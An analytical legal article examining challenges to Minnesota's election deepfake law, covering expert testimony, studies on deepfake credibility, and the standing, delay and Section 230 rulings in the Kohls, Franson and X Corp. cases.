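Jevin West, a professor at the University of Washington, directs its Center for an Informed Public, which studies misinformation. He told the court that ordinary people can now make a convincing deepfake in minutes at little cost, that social media can spread it to millions, and that the average viewer struggles to detect it. He also thought counterspeech was inadequate. The plaintiffs accepted most of this as background and mainly attacked his final paragraph, which they said gave a conclusion without any method to support it.

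Provinzino admitted all of West's declaration. She reasoned that experts may educate a court about general principles, and that they can give an opinion on whether counterspeech works because that is a question of fact. The plaintiffs had also argued that West contradicted a book he co-wrote in 2020, in which he said that regulating misinformation "runs afoul of the First Amendment". She found that they had quoted selectively. Later in the same paragraph, West and his co-author discuss an argument that could justify regulating social media.

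Provinzino has admitted West's declaration but has not yet had to decide whether he is right. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, neither expert considered whether something less restrictive than section 609.771 would be enough, and West implied that other ways of fighting deepfakes exist. This omission is important because California lost on the same issue.

Ellison had argued that nobody would believe the unlabelled Harris video. Provinzino rejected that argument and quoted Ellison's own expert, West, who had written that deepfakes are so realistic that "users often cannot tell whether they are real or not". The state will have this difficulty for as long as the case lasts, because it defends the law by saying that deepfakes fool people while arguing that these plaintiffs' deepfakes would not.

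### Do political deepfakes work?

The false citations made Hancock's declaration useless as evidence, but they do not make his claims about deepfakes false. The plaintiffs said that by exposing the citations they had demonstrated "the continuing vitality of counterspeech against AI fakery". But lawyers are paid to check their opponents' sources, and these lawyers had two weeks to do it and a judge who had to listen to the result. Someone who sees a video of a candidate the night before an election is in a very different position.

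FIRE says there is no evidence that deepfakes changed how people voted in 2024, and that people quickly expose fakes. The record of that year mostly supports FIRE. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed 78 election deepfakes for the Knight First Amendment Institute in December 2024. They found that half were not meant to deceive, and that people could have produced the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Still, one video's effect on an election is very hard to measure, so a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed. That uncertainty hurts the state more than FIRE, because the state has the burden of proof. In the California litigation, Ayers was asked to assess the conclusions of California's expert, and his declaration says the expert said only that political deepfakes "may" affect voters.

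Experiments give the state somewhat more support. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025), Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested deepfakes of politicians on 5,750 Americans. Up to half of the participants found the videos credible, but participants found the same false stories about as credible when they read them as headlines or heard them as audio. Short warnings only sometimes reduced the effect, and did so only somewhat.

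The findings partly support Minnesota's case, since many people do believe deepfakes and a general warning does not reliably prevent this. But Ellison told the court that the harms of deepfakes are "unique", and if a false headline is equally convincing, the state has to explain why it may jail people for one and not the other. The result also contradicts the claim for which Hancock had cited his own editorial. However, the videos were several years old when the study came out, and newer deepfakes might well be more convincing than text. The experiments also measured what people believed, not how they voted.

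Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky tested more specific warnings in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), which reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. Participants watched a deepfake of a person confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and some first read a warning that the video was fake. Most of the warned participants who were asked about the person's guilt still relied on the video, including people who said they believed the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky caution that their framing of the task could explain part of this. The effect might also be smaller in a campaign, because the person in the video was not a politician whom participants already liked or disliked.

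If the finding carries over to elections, it supports Ellison's claim that a correction cannot fully undo a deepfake. But it also creates a problem for his law, which lets people share a deepfake freely if a label keeps people from believing it, even though the video could still hurt the candidate. If labels do work, the state has to explain why it needs a criminal ban instead of a labelling requirement.

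## How the lawsuits by Kohls, Franson and X have fared

The courts have ruled on who may challenge section 609.771 and how soon a challenger must ask for an injunction. Franson is the only challenger who has shown standing, but she asked too late to get a preliminary injunction. The rulings so far have not depended on whether deepfakes sway voters.

### What the challengers add to FIRE's objections

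FIRE makes many of the same arguments as the challengers. Franson has a further worry because she is a legislator and would lose her seat if convicted. In *Plaintiffs Christopher Kohls & Mary Franson's Verified Complaint* (2024), she and Kohls called the law "a sledgehammer disguised as a pair of tweezers" and said that it permanently bars offenders from future offices. That overstates the penalty, because the bar applies to appointments and lasts only for the term at stake. A convicted legislator could apparently run again at the next election.

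Forfeiture is a severe penalty even without the exaggeration, because a court would have to remove someone the voters had chosen, however minor the post. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute argues that this penalty is unconstitutional in its own right and could only subvert the will of the people. The state can answer that Minnesota has long imposed forfeiture for other campaign crimes under section 211B.17, but that doesn't show that a state may impose it for political speech.

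Kohls and Franson also argue that the law discriminates by viewpoint, because it punishes fakes that injure a candidate but allows those the candidate approves. For example, a campaign could legally release a synthetic video of its own candidate speaking fluent Hmong, because she consented to it. If her opponent released an equally realistic video of her fumbling a question, that would be a crime if the law's other elements were met, because she would not have consented. The *Opening Brief of Christopher Kohls and Mary Franson* (2025) cites *Matal v. Tam* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on registering disparaging trademarks.

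The state's best reply is that the consent must come from the person shown, who need not be the candidate. A film star could agree to a fake of himself attacking the governor, and the law would allow it. On this view, the consent rule protects people's control over their own voice and face, whatever the message. That is a reasonable answer, but most of the fakes that worry legislators show a candidate, and the rule lets that candidate veto the hostile ones.

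X's main free speech argument is that if keeping a post up could lead to a prosecution, a platform will remove anything doubtful, including lawful satire, because it gains almost nothing from any single post. Rozenshtein, the University of Minnesota law professor, agreed about the incentive and predicted "a massive amount" of censorship, as Karnowski reported in *Elon Musk defends political deepfakes on X in latest free speech battle* (2025). He was "almost positive" that the courts would strike the law down. Senator Erin Maye Quade, the law's author in the state senate, called the law "clear and precise" and the lawsuit "petty".

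X's remaining argument is that the law conflicts with Section 230 by making platforms criminally liable for their users' deepfakes. Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws, so this argument does not depend on the First Amendment.

### Why Kohls lacked standing

Kohls and Franson filed their complaint on September 27, 2024, and asked for a preliminary injunction two weeks later. To have standing, Kohls needed to show that the law at least arguably covered his videos, which awkwardly meant arguing that his own jokes might fool a reasonable person. The complaint describes the Harris video as obviously far-fetched, but then makes fun of Governor Newsom by saying that what a reasonable person would believe is debatable, since Newsom "gives the outward appearance of being reasonable".

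Provinzino rejected the argument on January 10, 2025. The record included the Harris video and an imaginary phone call between Harris and Walz, which carried the same kind of parody label and notice. She held that the videos were not deepfakes under the statute, because no reasonable person who saw the labels would think the recordings were genuine, and that Kohls therefore had no reason to fear the law. Colloton and two colleagues on the Eighth Circuit agreed on February 9, 2026, and Colloton wrote that videos "labeled as parodies, are not deep fakes under the statute".

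Kohls's first fallback argument was that he also posted videos without labels, but he had given the trial court no evidence of any. His second was that the law would frighten other people out of sharing his work, which would cost him income. Colloton accepted that a plaintiff can sometimes sue over a law's effect on third parties, but Kohls had not shown that anyone had held back from sharing his work or that he had lost any money. Both arguments failed for lack of evidence, and the appeals court left him free to offer more.

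The main holding is harder to assess. In their *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026), which asked all the court's active judges to reconsider the case, Kohls and Franson pointed out that the word "parody" appeared in the video's YouTube title but not in the video itself. The statute's realism test does not mention titles, captions or disclaimers, and they accused the panel of inventing "a labeled-as-parody exception".

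The court's reading is still sensible, because people see a video together with the page it appears on. But it has the odd consequence that the same file can be lawful on Kohls's page and a deepfake on Musk's, so its legal status can change each time someone reposts it.

Kohls and Franson also argued in their petition that the panel had used the wrong test. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), a challenge to an Ohio law against false campaign statements, the Supreme Court allowed people to sue if a law "arguably" forbids what they plan to say, without having to prove that it does. But in *Christian Action League v. Freeman* (2022), an Eighth Circuit panel asked whether the statute made the plaintiff's conduct a crime, and one judge dissented. Kohls and Franson cited decisions from six other federal appeals courts that apply the more lenient test. In December 2025, Provinzino wrote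 in X's case that it was "not entirely clear" which test applied in the Eighth Circuit.

Provinzino had found that Kohls's videos were not even arguably covered by the statute. Colloton decided that they were not covered, without saying whether they arguably were. Kohls probably should have passed the more lenient test of arguable coverage. His evidence that people were deceived was weak, since Newsom and Klobuchar were reacting to Musk's unlabelled copy. But it is at least arguable that the statute is about the recording alone, even if a court would eventually reject that reading.

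### Franson's sixteen-month delay

Franson did have standing, because she had reposted the Harris video without a label and a reasonable person could arguably have believed it. The Douglas County Attorney had sworn that he was not investigating anyone under the law and had no present plans to enforce it. The district court gave this no weight, because he had not pointed to an official policy or a long history of not enforcing the law, and he could still decide to enforce it later.

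Franson had standing, but to get a preliminary injunction she also had to show that she was likely to suffer irreparable harm while the case went on. Courts treat a long, unexplained delay as a sign that the harm is not urgent. Walz signed the law on May 26, 2023, and Franson asked for the injunction on October 11, 2024, more than sixteen months later. Provinzino cited cases in which courts had found delays of eight, eleven and twelve months too long, and noted that Kohls had challenged California's law in court on the day Newsom signed it.

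Franson's explanations did not help her much. She said she had not realised how broad the law was until July 29, 2024, when another legislator posted a reminder about it. Provinzino replied that ignorance of the law is no excuse, especially for someone who voted for it. At the hearing, Franson's lawyer said there had been no elections in 2023, although there had been state and local elections that year. On appeal, Franson said only that there had been no federal elections. Colloton answered that she had described sharing videos of "real politicians" and had not limited her claim to federal candidates.

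Franson's best reply was that the legislature had changed the law in July 2024, so she had waited only about three months to sue. Colloton rejected this because the amendments left the basic ban on spreading deepfakes in place. In his view, what she wanted to do had arguably been a crime since May 2023.

This answer is adequate for her challenge to the ban as a whole, but it doesn't fully address two parts of her case. The first is forfeiture, which did not exist before 2024. A politician who would risk a $1,000 fine for a joke might well be unwilling to risk her seat. The second is timing, because she reposted the Harris video on July 27, 2024, 101 days before the general election and so outside the original 90-day window for that election. The complaint relies on the new window before party conventions, since the Democratic convention opened on August 19. The repost did fall within 90 days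 of Minnesota's August primary, which might have been enough under the old law, but Harris was not on that ballot.

However, Franson shared both the Harris video and the picture of Walz's flying forearms after the law took effect. The law had not stopped her from posting that sort of material, which makes the claim of urgency less convincing.

Provinzino's second reason for refusing the injunction was that Franson's harm was "self-inflicted" because she had voted for the law. Colloton mentioned the vote only as evidence that Franson had known about the law from the start. That is a better use of the vote, because a legislator's vote does not make a statute constitutional, and legislators sometimes discover later that they voted for a bad law.

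The dispute also extends to whether delay should count at all when free speech is at stake. The Supreme Court has said that losing First Amendment freedoms "for even minimal periods of time" is irreparable injury. Franson argued that a law which is still deterring speech does fresh harm every day, however long the speaker has waited. She relied on *Ng v. Board of Regents* (2023), in which the Eighth Circuit said that delay matters only if the harm has already happened and cannot be undone. Provinzino had cited the same case for the opposite conclusion, that unreasonable delay is enough to refuse an injunction. Without discussing *Ng*, Colloton relied on *Benisek v. Lamone* (2018), in which the Supreme Court expected "reasonable diligence" even from plaintiffs alleging a First Amendment violation.

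In September 2026, a federal judge in Minnesota also relied mainly on delay in refusing to block the state's ban on "nudification" technology for Musk's company xAI, which had waited three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. But the appeals court put that ban on hold in October, CBS News reported in *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*.

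### What remains of the Kohls and Franson case

Colloton was unimpressed that the plaintiffs, after losing in January 2025, had appealed and agreed to pause the trial court case during the appeal, when they could have pressed on towards a final judgment. Their lawyer told the appeals judges that they wanted "guidance" on the constitutional questions. Colloton replied that the court "does not sit to dispense guidance" on matters it does not need to decide.

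On April 1, 2026, the full court refused to rehear the case and gave no reasons, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. The Liberty Justice Center had argued in its brief that judges should not read an unwritten parody exception into a law to turn a plaintiff away. An investigation can harm a speaker even if a court later finds no crime.

The lawsuit itself is still pending. Colloton wrote that Franson may still seek a permanent injunction despite her delay, because different considerations apply to permanent relief. Her lawyers say the case is on hold for possible coordination with X's lawsuit.

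### X Corp. v. Ellison

X filed its own suit on April 23, 2025, and the case was also assigned to Provinzino. On July 3 she paused X's constitutional claims until the Eighth Circuit ruled on Kohls and Franson's appeal. She let the Section 230 claim proceed and invited both sides to seek a ruling on it from the written pleadings, as internetcases described in *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*. This gave X a chance to defeat the law without arguing about free speech or the effects of deepfakes.

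X took the chance in August and lost on December 2, 2025. Provinzino held that X lacked standing to bring its Section 230 claim, so she did not decide whether Section 230 overrides the Minnesota law. X lacked standing because nothing in its papers showed that it ever spreads deepfakes with the intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. Its lawyer "admitted as much at oral argument", she wrote, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. X had said it leaves users to correct misleading posts through replies and Community Notes, its system of user-written corrections, which made the company look like a bystander with no interest in who won. Musk did share the Harris video, but he is not a plaintiff.

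The ruling also weakens X's argument about over-removal. If a platform that only hosts a deepfake lacks the required intent, it has little reason to fear prosecution and less reason to delete lawful posts. Telling X that a video is fake would make it aware of the fake, but wouldn't give it the intent to influence the election. However, a prosecutor might infer intent if a platform left a fake up after a candidate complained, and a cautious platform might remove posts to avoid that risk.

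X was in an easier position in California, where it challenged AB 2655. That law gave platforms 72 hours to take down a reported deepfake, according to The Denver Gazette's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. Mendez permanently blocked it in August 2025 because it conflicted with Section 230, as MLex reported in *California election deepfake law permanently blocked by US judge* (2025). He did not rule on the free speech arguments against it, so this decision, unlike his ruling on AB 2839, is no precedent for FIRE's First Amendment case.

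X could easily show an injury in California because AB 2655 imposed requirements on platforms, while Minnesota's law does not mention them. If Minnesota ever prosecuted X over a user's post, Mendez's reasoning would support a Section 230 defence, but it does not help X show that a prosecution is likely.

X has since amended its complaint. In September 2026 Ellison asked Provinzino to dismiss the new version, arguing that X still had not shown a credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. No ruling on his request had been reported by early December.

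### What the rulings mean for FIRE's objections

FIRE worried that officials would treat obvious parody as a crime. The rulings make that much less likely for people who label their work. Eric Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet law, wrote after the January 2025 decision that Kohls had in effect won a declaration that he was not violating the law. In *Court Denies Preliminary Injunction Against Minnesota's Anti-"Deepfakes" Law*, he wondered whether the word "parody" was enough or whether Kohls had also needed the notice about altered sound and visuals. Colloton relied on the parody label alone, which suggests that it is enough.

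The protection is incomplete because state courts would hear any prosecution, and a federal court's reading of a Minnesota statute does not bind them. Ellison's office has argued that the law protects satire and parody, so it would struggle to argue the opposite later. But a county attorney or a rival candidate can also go to court, and neither has to share Ellison's view.

Goldman's larger criticism is that the law now works like a compulsory labelling rule, because a satirist who leaves the label off has to guess whether a court will find the joke obvious enough. He doubted that judges can decide this predictably, and was not sure himself whether the picture of Walz's forearms was a parody or "just stupid". If he is right about the law's effect, the state may have to defend it against FIRE's objections to compelled labels as well as to a ban.

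The rulings confirm that FIRE had reason to worry for people who repost unlabelled videos. Both courts thought the law arguably covered what Franson did, though a conviction would require much more than that.

People who repost deepfakes may have a defence that FIRE's criticism of the Minnesota law leaves out. Section 230 protects users of online services as well as the companies that run them, and Goldman thought it was "obviously in play" because Franson had shared someone else's video. If a court agreed, the law could reach people who make and post deepfakes but not most of those who only share them. Franson's suit does not raise the point, and X's attempt to raise Section 230 on its own behalf ended before Provinzino considered its substance.

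The First Amendment question is still open. Provinzino wrote in January 2025 that a decision on Franson's constitutional claims "will eventually be made". Franson is in the best position to get that decision because she has established standing and her delay does not prevent her from seeking a permanent injunction.
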